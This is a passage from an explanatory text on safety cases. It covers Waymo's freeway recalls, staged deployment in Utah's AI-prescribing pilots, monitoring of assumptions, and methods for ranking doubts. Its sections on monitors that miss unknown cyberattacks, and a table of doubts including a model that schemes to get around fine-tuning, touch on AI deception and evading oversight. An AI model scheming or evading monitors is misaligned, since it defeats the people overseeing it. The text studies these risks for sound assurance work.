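A limit reduces exposure to a dangerous condition without removing it entirely, because the system will sometimes fail to notice that conditions have changed. The remaining risk per trip is

q × m × f,

where q is the share of trips that meet the condition, m is the chance that the car misses it, and f is the chance of a failure when it does.

The driverless car in the earlier example failed on 1 in 100,000 clear trips and 1 in 1,000 foggy ones. Suppose it now stops in fog but misses the fog on 1 foggy trip in 50. In the first city, where 5% of trips are foggy, the remaining risk from fog is

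0.05 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one failure per million trips. Adding the clear trips gives 10.5 failures per million requested trips.

| City | Share of foggy trips | Failures per million trips, without the limit | Failures per million requested trips, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 5% | 59.5 | 10.5 |
| Coastal city | 20% | 208 | 12 |

With the limit, the failure rate is only about 14% higher on the coast, instead of 3.5 times as high. The claim that the car fails on fewer than 1 trip in 10,000 is then true in both cities, so the developer no longer needs to know exactly how common fog is.

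The table leaves out the danger of stopping. If fog sets in mid-trip and each stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, stopping adds 19.6 failures per million requested trips in the coastal city, more than clear-weather driving and missed fog combined. If the risk of each stop reached 1 in 1,000, stopping would be as dangerous as driving on through the fog.

A shared condition can also make many cars stop at once. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions a 2025 power cut in San Francisco that left Waymo cars stopped in the middle of city streets. At least a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis also stopped abruptly in traffic in China. A hundred stationary cars could block an ambulance, which is more serious than the nuisance caused by one.

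A guard can appear to save a lot of testing. Showing directly that the car fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 foggy trips takes about 30,000 foggy trips without a failure. With a guard, a foggy trip goes wrong only if the guard misses the fog and the car then fails, ignoring the risk of the stop itself. The developer can aim for a rate below 1 in 100 for each, since these multiply to 1 in 10,000. That takes about 600 foggy trips, 300 to test the guard and 300 with the guard switched off to test the driving. The combined claim is a little weaker, because two results at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% confidence in both together.

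The second test measures f in fog generally, but f has to be the failure rate in the fog that the guard misses. If the guard and the driving software use the same cameras, a dirty lens could make the guard miss the fog and the car miss a pedestrian. To measure f directly, the developer would need 300 trips on which the guard had missed the fog. At one miss per 100 foggy trips, collecting them would take 30,000 foggy trips, the number that the guard was supposed to make unnecessary.

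Nearly all of the saving therefore depends on the guard and the driving software failing independently. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against simply assuming this, even for components developed by separate teams. A visibility meter that shares no parts with the car's cameras would make the assumption easier to defend but would not remove the need for evidence.

### Conditions that sensors cannot detect

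Visibility, wind speed and location are fairly easy to measure, but sensors can detect some other conditions only for a moment. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars over their handling of intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer before something temporarily obstructed the officer. The officer was still in charge of the intersection, but a car that relies on what it can see at each moment would miss that. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

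A user's intentions are even harder to check. Suppose a company allows its AI model to look for security flaws only for people defending their own networks. An attacker can send exactly the same request as a defender, so no analysis of the text will distinguish them. In the formula above, m could be close to 1 for an attacker who lies well, in which case the limit would have almost no effect.

The company can replace intent with a condition it can check, such as a verified identity or written permission from the network's owner. This keeps out many attackers, but the safety case then assumes that people with permission will not misuse it and that nobody has stolen their accounts. These may be better assumptions, but someone will still have to examine them.

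Sometimes another organisation can supply the missing information. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials may declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. A car then does not have to work out that a street is part of a police operation. This depends on officials issuing the notice promptly, as Waymo's flood controls depended on the weather service.

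### The cost of limits and of extending them

In the coastal city, a car that stops in fog is unavailable for a fifth of the trips that people want. Waymo's customers have also lost service. Semafor reported that the company suspended its service in six American cities after the floods of May 2026. Waymo also took its cars off freeways that spring, so passengers had to take slower routes. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that people in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about journey times before the cars were first allowed on highways.

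These losses put pressure on a developer to widen the limits again, and each extension brings back doubts that the old limit had made irrelevant. For example, if a car has never driven in fog, its record is no help in deciding whether to allow it to drive in fog.

Regulators may also want new documents. On 21 November 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo. CBS News reported that in Southern California the company had until then been able to operate mainly within Los Angeles city limits. The extension, described in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, covers a new type of vehicle and more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento. In the letter, Waymo asks a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan dated January 2026. Waymo needed the commission's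 approval before it could carry passengers in San Diego, which it hoped to do by mid-2026.

Extending the map to San Diego requires evidence from San Diego, or at least evidence that it resembles the old area, even though the software stays the same. The city has its own mix of weather, road layouts and roadworks.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's experience on freeways is a harder test of enforced limits, because the car has to recognise a closed lane and keep out of it. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account.

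In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

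The remedy improved the car's recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June. Freeway rides were due to return to the Bay Area a few days after 30 July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

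The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two of the incidents behind the decision. On 5 November three cars entered a closure on Route 101, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Claims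 Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026), but its cars kept serving ordinary streets.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for the closed lanes and one for the hand signals. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

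Keeping cars off freeways is much easier to enforce reliably than keeping them away from lane closures. A map already shows which roads are freeways, so Waymo can exclude them before a trip begins. Lane closures come and go, and a car may have to recognise one from a few cones at high speed. But excluding freeways also rules out all the freeway trips that would have gone well. A developer that wants to keep those trips has to exclude only the lane closures, and to do that its cars must recognise closures reliably, which is much of the problem it was hoping to avoid.

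The 13 entries in the spring happened on only three days, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a hundred cars passing one closure correctly is much weaker evidence than correct passes at a hundred different closures. Waymo reported the entries but not how many closures its cars avoided, so m in the calculation above is unknown. To show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, they would need to encounter about 3,000 different closures without entering any.

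A developer cannot assume that a software update has restored a limit. Federal investigators are asking whether Waymo's remedy stopped its cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, since most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. The DMV now wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the freeway restriction. That is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's demand that a developer settle a doubt before deployment, although the DMV lets the cars run on other roads.

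Waymo's overall record is good. According to company figures reported by Potter, its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes on driverless trips than human drivers. These figures are compatible with the failures in closed lanes, because Waymo says the California incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. The record is evidence about the average mile, but provides little evidence about the danger to a road worker behind a row of cones. The entries also do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who drive into work zones too.

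The good record also complicates the case for the ban, because some passengers will drive themselves on the freeway rather than accept a slower ride on ordinary streets. If the 82% figure held on freeways, each mile that moved from a Waymo car to a human driver would carry more than five times the risk of an injury crash. But that figure covers all driving and may not apply to freeways. Working out whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes would require separate crash rates for freeways and an estimate of how many passengers switch to driving themselves.

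## The view that assumptions should be monitored in staged deployment

Supporters of staged deployment treat an assumption that cannot be tested before launch as a hypothesis. For example, a drone service may assume that its pilots will keep heeding wind warnings even after months of false ones, which nobody can check before the service opens. The team writes down what evidence would show the assumption to be false, starts with a small number of flights, and expands the service only as long as no such evidence appears.

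### Deciding in advance what would overturn an assumption

The approach has roots in military planning. In the late 1980s, the research organisation RAND was helping the US Army to plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been projecting current trends forward, which is a poor guide when trends break, as they did when the Soviet empire collapsed. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe an alternative that starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

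1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail in the period the plan covers.
3. Define "signposts", which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Define "shaping actions", which usually help to keep an assumption true.
5. Define "hedging actions", which prepare for its failure.

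In the later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar illustrates the steps with a dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost for the assumption that the weather will be good. Reserving a table is a shaping action, and joining an auto club in case the car breaks down is a hedging action.

Clear signposts can be hard to find. Participants in an Army workshop imagined a future in which the Army no longer played the main part in keeping the world stable, perhaps because the United Nations had taken over. One UN intervention would not establish this, nor would three out of four. Despite a concerted effort, the participants found no single event that would. Signposts were easier to define for new weapons, because a rival first has to demonstrate the technology and then takes a fairly predictable time to put it into service.

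Safety cases have both kinds of assumption. A new tower beside the drone's route is as easy to see as a weapons demonstration. A gradual loss of respect for warnings among pilots is more like the UN example. One ignored warning is weak evidence, so the team has to decide beforehand how many would be enough to show that the assumption no longer holds.

Dewar and colleagues also say that a planner can safely wait for a signpost if the warning will come early enough for the response to take effect, or if the response is quick enough to help even after the assumption has failed. Otherwise the planner should consider acting now. This is a good test of which contextual assumptions a team can leave to monitoring. A tower takes months to build, so the operator has time to change the route. But if a drone needs 40 seconds to land, the operator can't wait for proof that gusts build up faster than expected.

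Leveson (2015) brought these ideas into safety engineering in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak. Companies more often track general measures, such as maintenance backlogs, that are not based on the assumptions made about their particular systems. Leveson doubts that collecting more of these helps. NASA was gathering 600 measurements a month on the space shuttle before it lost *Columbia*, and none helped predict the loss.

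Leveson distinguishes signposts, which designers define in advance along with a response, from "assumption checking", in which managers keep asking during operation whether the assumptions still hold. Only assumption checking can catch a change that the designers did not foresee.

### Choosing which assumptions to watch

A large safety case may have more assumptions than anyone can monitor. Dewar and colleagues would shorten the list, if necessary, by dropping the assumptions with the lowest risk, where risk is roughly importance multiplied by the probability of failure. They advise against doing this too early, because planners who did so might once have dropped the possibility that the Soviet threat in Europe would disappear.

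Leveson would avoid estimating probabilities at all. She sorts failures of assumptions into possible and impossible, and wants any that could happen in the system's lifetime to be taken seriously. One of her reasons is the Boeing 787's lithium-ion battery. Engineers had assumed one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000.

Her two categories still require some judgement of likelihood. She lets engineers ignore a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is possible but very implausible, and she concedes that plausibility is arguably a proxy for likelihood. It is still easier to agree that pilots could come to ignore warnings than to agree that the probability of this is 3%.

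Leveson adds that revisiting assumptions occasionally is "not expensive". That is true of checking for new towers, but a team that wants to know how a car performs in fog still needs thousands of trips in fog. Monitoring costs less mainly because paying customers make those trips, and the main objection to monitoring is that it relies on customers to do this.

There is little evidence on how well the method works. Dewar says the surprises that planners have avoided are difficult to count, so he offers examples instead. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done so. The company was less surprised than it might have been, but not much better prepared.

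### Connecting indicators to the safety case

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, uses "safety performance indicators". Each one pairs a measurement with a threshold for a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer has the support it needs, even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose a driverless-car company claims that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes. An indicator for this claim would count entries and closures, and could reveal a problem that crash statistics miss.

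In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the "dynamic safety case", which engineers keep up to date throughout a system's life. The engineers identify the argument's weak points, monitor them, analyse what new data mean for the claims, and change the system or the case in response. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* called for research on when and how developers should update their cases after deployment. That December, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the dynamic safety case to frontier AI. They combined UL 4600's indicators with arguments that software can partly check, so that a developer could revise a case about cyberattacks as the model and its surroundings changed.

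The subjective-logic method for updating confidence while a system runs followed in 2026. But Gohar and colleagues point out that existing frameworks for continuous assurance need triggers specified in advance and do not support changes of context. This is a serious limitation for assumptions about the environment. Software can count gusts above a limit, but it won't detect that the city has approved a new tower unless somebody has set it up to check for that.

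### From an indicator to an action

For monitoring to protect anyone, a measurement has to lead to a decision. The drone operator might set this out as follows for its assumption about gusts, with invented numbers:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Gusts exceed the forecast by more than 3 metres per second on at most 1% of flights |
| Indicator | The strongest gust measured on each flight, minus the forecast gust |
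| Threshold | Six or more such flights in a month of 200 flights |
| Owner | The safety manager, identified by name, who has authority to restrict flights |
| Action | Lower the wind limit for take-off the same day, mark the claim about wind as unsupported, and review the records within two weeks |

At a rate of 1%, the operator should expect two such flights a month. If flights are independent, six or more will occur by chance in 1.6% of months, so a false alarm will come about once every five years. If the true rate rises to 5%, the chance of an alarm in any month is 94%. But if it rises only to 2%, the chance is 21%, and the operator will wait nearly five months on average for an alarm.

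A threshold of four would reveal a rise to 2% in less than two months on average, but would cause a false alarm about every seven months even if the assumption were true. The operator has to choose between late warnings and false ones, and the safety manager may start to ignore warnings if too many are false. One stormy week could also affect several flights, so the operator might do better to count days than flights.

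Leveson's account of the Bhopal disaster shows why the last two rows of the table matter. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas. The plant had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool, and staff had raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years earlier had found many safety devices inoperable or inadequate, but the parent company, Union Carbide, did not make sure the plant fixed them. A monitoring plan therefore needs a rule about who may change a threshold and a person who must act when the indicator crosses it.

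The owner does not have to work for the operator. Dewar and colleagues note that another organisation may be better placed to watch a signpost, as the intelligence services are when the signpost concerns foreign weapons. In the drone example, the city's planning office will know about a new tower long before the safety manager does.

### Keeping a record of doubts that remain open

Monitoring may go on for years, and the people who understood an assumption may leave. Gohar and colleagues designed their Defeater Cards partly to prevent this loss of knowledge. They drew on 46 papers to identify 16 things that a record of a doubt should cover, and arranged them under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. These are some of the entries on the card for the drone that avoids other aircraft by combining several sensors:

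| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Underlying assumption | Sensor noise follows the same pattern in every environment |
| Trigger | Mixed visibility, such as glare near the horizon or partial cloud |
| Residual risk | The drone may still miss another aircraft, and several sensors may degrade together |
| Status | Open |

According to the card, when individual sensors are poorly calibrated, combining them amplifies the errors they share. On two of eight test flights, the resulting loss of confidence delayed an evasive manoeuvre past a two-second limit between detection and action. The team found the problem in simulated trials and confirmed it on real flights in the Arizona desert. An operator who flies the drone in a snowy or coastal region would be testing the assumption again.

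Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, an unresolved doubt leaves the affected claim unsupported. On the monitoring view, a few flights might still go ahead with the precautions on the card, including cautious alerts and, if possible, a quick descent or landing. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many other aircraft are nearby.

An operator would have to add an owner and an indicator to the card before using it for monitoring. The indicator could be how often the drone switches between "avoid" and "ignore" in each kind of light. Under "monitoring and mitigation", the card lists only a restriction on the camera's angle, with no indicator or threshold. Its "who" section records the reviewers' expertise, and Gohar and colleagues recommend leaving out names for privacy.

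Gohar and colleagues found from their own experience that people using the cards produced records that reviewers could understand. They have not yet run user studies, so it is unknown whether the cards help an ordinary team notice a failed assumption sooner.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescribing

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first-time prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians review its work in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot also limits the system to a short list of topical treatments.

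By the earlier formula, 100 cases without a serious error would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate of serious errors is below about 3%. With 500 such cases, the limit would be about 0.6%, which still allows 6 serious errors per 1,000 patients. The next table shows how likely reviewers are to see at least one serious error, assuming they recognise every one.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing one in 100 cases | Chance of seeing one in 500 cases |
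|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

The stages are very good at finding common errors but poor at finding rare ones. If physicians recognise only four in five serious errors, the limits rise to about 3.7% and 0.75%.

This review could fail to test some assumptions about patients at all. For example, certain topical acne drugs are unsuitable during pregnancy. If a patient gives a wrong answer about pregnancy and the physician sees only that answer, the prescription will look correct. Reviewing 500 such decisions would not test whether patients answer accurately. Somebody would have to contact a sample of patients and ask again.

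Later patients may also differ from early ones. Suppose a group prone to bad reactions makes up 2% of the first 500 patients and 10% of those who follow. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula for a changed mix then raises the limit from 0.6% to 3%, as if reviewers had seen only 100 cases.

After the 500th patient, detection depends on the size of the weekly sample. If a physician checks a random 5% of prescriptions, the system will make an average of 20 serious errors by the time one appears in the sample. This average is the same for any error rate, because each error has a 1 in 20 chance of being sampled. A lower rate only spreads the 20 errors over a longer period. Patients' complaints may reveal the problem earlier.

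The Utah Department of Commerce's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), limits the pilot to 12 months from launch unless the parties extend it. The company must have an effective plan for monitoring "both identified and potential risks". All parties must sign any change to the safety protocol, which makes it harder for the company to loosen a threshold quietly, as the plant at Bhopal did. The company may also share data with state-vetted auditors, so that they can assess its results too.

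In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and hypertension. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes larger stages, in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If no serious errors occurred, the results would support an upper limit on the serious error rate of about 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after both.

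These safeguards did not satisfy the state's medical licensing board. In April 2026, it strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter recommending this, as Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes. The state then added three pilots in October, covering the acne prescriptions, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

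### Exposing people while evidence accumulates

Staged deployment tests a system on people who may be harmed if an assumption is false. In the second stage of the acne pilot, patients can start treatment before a physician has reviewed the decision. If the true rate of serious errors were 0.6%, two or three of the 400 patients in that stage would probably receive a seriously wrong prescription.

The agreement gives patients some protection, since the company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical or medical harm. But liability helps patients only after they have been harmed, and only if they can trace the harm to the prescription. Patients at least choose to use the service, whereas people living under a drone's route may never have agreed to take part in a test.

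Supporters reply that small first stages keep the harm low, which is convincing for common failures. If the AI made serious errors in 5% of cases, about five errors would appear among the first 100 patients, and the physician could stop those prescriptions. If the company instead started with 10,000 patients and no review, about 500 people would receive a seriously wrong prescription.

Staged deployment is weaker for rare failures. An error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of going unseen in the first 500 cases. After 500 safe cases, an error rate at the 0.6% limit would still produce an average of three serious errors in the next 500. The company could expand more slowly, but to keep the expected number below 0.3 at every stage, it could add only about a tenth of its previous total each time. Growing from 500 patients to 10,000 would then take 32 stages.

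Whether monitoring during staged deployment is enough depends on how much harm a failure could do. If a drug causes a rare skin reaction in one patient, the company can withdraw it. If a failure could kill thousands of people at once, the developer would discover it too late, so it would need other protection before the first stage.

Supporters also want deployment to be reversible. A drone operator can ground its fleet within minutes, and an acne patient can usually stop using a cream. But a developer that publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers that make it work, can't retrieve the copies. Even when the model runs only on the developer's own computers, switching it off doesn't undo an attack that has already happened. Under Dewar and colleagues' test, a team can safely wait for a warning only if its response will still help when the warning arrives.

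### Doubts about the monitor itself

Engineers know what a gust is and can check a gust monitor against a better instrument. But a monitor for new kinds of harm has to detect something that nobody has described, such as the new types of cyberattack in the seven-day shutdown example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

When such a monitor reports nothing, either there is no attack or it has missed one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of attack is under way, and the monitor would detect half of all such attacks. If it reports nothing, the chance of an attack falls only to about 5%. If it would detect 95% of them, the chance falls to about 0.6%. A month without alerts is therefore reassuring only if the monitor is known to be good at detecting attacks, and nobody can measure what share of unknown attacks it would detect.

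The developer can test the monitor by staging attacks without telling the staff who watch it. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to look for flaws in safety cases, and outsiders could also invent attacks that the developer would not think of. The monitor is clearly inadequate if it misses these attacks. Passing the test is useful evidence, but the monitor could still miss attacks that nobody imagined.

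The remaining reply is resilience, which means limiting the damage when the monitor fails. The drone's quick descent is an example, because it may prevent a collision even if nobody knows why the sensors disagree. Hospitals and banks can keep backups and separate their most important systems, so that a cyberattack does less harm in the days before anyone notices it. These measures protect against unfamiliar attacks as well as known ones. But the AI developer does not run the hospitals, so a safety case that relies on their backups contains another assumption about the environment.

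## Whether analysts can tell in advance which doubts matter, and who should judge

A drone team with forty doubts and money for ten investigations gains from ranking the doubts only if its early estimates are informative. Suppose five of the forty doubts are both true and serious. If the team picked ten at random, it would find 1.25 of the five on average, and none about 22% of the time. With a perfect ranking, it would find all five.

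The four views depend on the ranking to different degrees. Proportionate effort depends on it most, because the team may never look at the thirty doubts it ranked lowest. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter standard, the team eventually addresses every doubt, although accepting one as minor also relies on an early estimate. A broad limit, such as keeping cars off freeways, can protect people even from dangers that nobody ranked. A team that relies on monitoring must choose which assumptions to watch, so it needs at least a rough ranking.

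A direct test would be to record a team's estimates of which doubts matter, investigate every doubt, and compare the findings with the estimates. The available evidence is less direct, and much of it concerns whether people trust such estimates or agree on them.

### Why practitioners distrust the numbers

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems for an average of 16 years. Thirteen had a negative opinion of methods that express confidence as a number, one had a positive opinion, two had never heard of such methods, and three gave unclear answers.

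Some of the critics doubted that the methods work at all. They said "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers who rightly trust numbers elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too. One participant imagined telling a regulator that a system was safe with 86% confidence and then having to defend that figure. Others objected to the inputs, an objection that matters more for ranking. One did not believe that people who understand their own processes well can reliably turn that understanding into a number. Another pointed out that two analysts might choose totally different numbers, and asked whom to trust.

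Eleven of the 13 critics knew of the methods but had never used them on a real system. Only two of the 19 participants had done so, and one of them was the sole supporter. The result therefore reflects the methods' reputation more than their performance. Diemert and colleagues also recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the group may not be typical.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) describe an earlier survey with a more favorable result. Of 21 safety experts, 13 agreed that one such method would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. But the experts had just watched a presentation about the method, and people in surveys sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want.

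The one supporter in the interviews had found that experts are better at correcting a figure than at producing one, even when the starting figure is arbitrary. This may well be true, but giving experts a starting figure can lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees.

All 19 practitioners relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers, 12 had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. One participant's company had produced a safety case for each release of its product before it first tried to doubt one systematically. It found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. One person's recollection is limited evidence, but it suggests that an organised search for doubts can find many problems that ordinary review misses. It doesn't show that the company could have told in advance which of the 25 mattered.

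Participants also complained that they had no guidance on when to stop looking for defeaters. Failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through the ways parts can fail, at least has guidelines for deciding when the analysis is complete.

### When the arithmetic distorts the estimates

Even good estimates can produce a bad ranking if the calculation distorts them. The scoring formula for defeaters includes the rise in confidence in the top claim, so the team needs a way to calculate how confidence in the lower parts of the argument affects confidence in that claim. Graydon and Holloway of NASA tested twelve proposed methods by altering the proposals' own examples.

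They obtained implausible results from nine of the twelve. Two others lacked a worked example they could reproduce, and the example for the last was not a suitable starting point.

One of the nine methods uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which records separately how far the evidence supports a claim, how far it counts against it, and how much remains uncertain. Graydon and Holloway applied the method to a system with 21 hazards. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, gave good results for 19 of them and a very bad result for the twentieth, with 0.05 for the claim and 0.90 against. The last hazard had fairly good evidence of other kinds. They then described the first 19 hazards as a single hazard and repeated the calculation.

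| Assessment of the claim that all hazards are under control | 21 hazards | First 19 merged into one |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.765 | 0.079 |
| Evidence against | 0.139 | 0.053 |
| Uncertainty | 0.096 | 0.868 |

The system and the evidence about its behaviour are the same in both versions. In the first, the good results mask a bad one that somebody ought to investigate. In the second, support collapses because of how the list is written. A drone team could list the weather as one hazard or split it into wind, ice, fog and so on. With this method, that choice could affect how much the team seems to gain by settling a doubt about gusts.

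Another method gave about 89% confidence that the system was safe, starting from 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. The result fell only to 86% when Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, and rose only to 90% when they raised it to 99.9%. A team that ranked doubts with this method would conclude that checking the list for missing hazards could raise its confidence by less than four percentage points. That is a serious error for doubts about the environment, because the system may always fail in a condition missing from the list.

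Bloomfield and Rushby's reply rests on a rule of Assurance 2.0, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also stresses, that people must check that an argument is sound before they calculate anything. Under that rule, the bad result for the twentieth hazard and the untrustworthy list of hazards would both be open defeaters, whatever number the calculation produced. The reply deals with both examples, but it also means that the number comes too late to help rank doubts.

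Graydon and Holloway also suggest three tests of whether a method can be trusted. Different people should get similar results when they apply it to the same argument. The method should also give similar results for acceptable arguments that different people write about the same system. Finally, systems that score higher should have fewer accidents. Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that the last test is difficult because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

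Doubts would provide more data than accidents, since one safety case may have a hundred doubts and many of them get a definite answer within months. A company could record its estimate for each doubt and later check whether it had confirmed more of the doubts it ranked high than of those it ranked low. It would also have to investigate a random sample of the low-ranked doubts, because otherwise the ones it wrongly dismissed would never appear in the results.

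### How steady the estimates are

The same person may judge the same argument differently on different occasions. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge the strength of conclusions on a five-point scale. When a student judged the same conclusion from the same premises a second time, the typical difference was between 0.62 and 1.03 points, depending on the kind of argument. Experienced engineers may be more consistent, but nobody with errors that large could reliably rank two doubts that are one point apart.

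*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries to get steadier estimates from a panel of 50 simulated experts. All 50 were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI language model, playing 40 different roles such as economist and futurist. The procedure adapts the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the panel's answers and then revise their estimates. It stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose estimates changed least between rounds.

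The researchers first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus, even though the humans sometimes had over six months' more news. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, for example, about 70% of them happen.

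Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can rank events by likelihood. If 40 out of 100 events happen, a forecaster who said "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which events were more likely. The simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans did, which can improve calibration but makes likely events harder to tell from unlikely ones.

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about a cyber-misuse safety case was true. The researchers ran the procedure ten times.

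| Doubt | Average estimate | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have incentives not to shut the model down | 67% | 6 points |
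| Evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 points |
| The developer cannot see all enhancements to the model | 62% | 7 points |
| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

Seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%. The estimates for the doubts about monitoring and shutdown, which the same paper uses to demonstrate its scoring formula, are only four points apart. If results vary independently between runs and follow a normal distribution, about one run in three would reverse their order.

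Averaging over many runs would make the order more repeatable but not much more useful. The highest of the seven estimates is only 18% larger than the lowest, while one investigation can easily take a hundred times as much work as another. If the team divides each estimate by effort, its guesses about effort will determine almost the whole ranking.

The panel did clearly separate one doubt from the rest, the possibility that a model might scheme. That could be a real insight, or it could reflect what people had written about scheming by October 2023, when the model's training data ended. The paper rightly treats the small variation between runs as a sign of consistency, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, and showing them each other's answers makes those answers more alike.

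Disagreement among the copies may be more informative. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed more, although the result fell just short of statistical significance. A team could look more closely at doubts on which the copies disagree.

GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, which may well make better forecasts. Testing them on doubts about the environment is harder than testing them on Metaculus, where every question gets a definite answer. For example, if no emergency occurs, we may never learn whether a company's managers would have ignored the shutdown protocol in one.

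### Doubts written by language models

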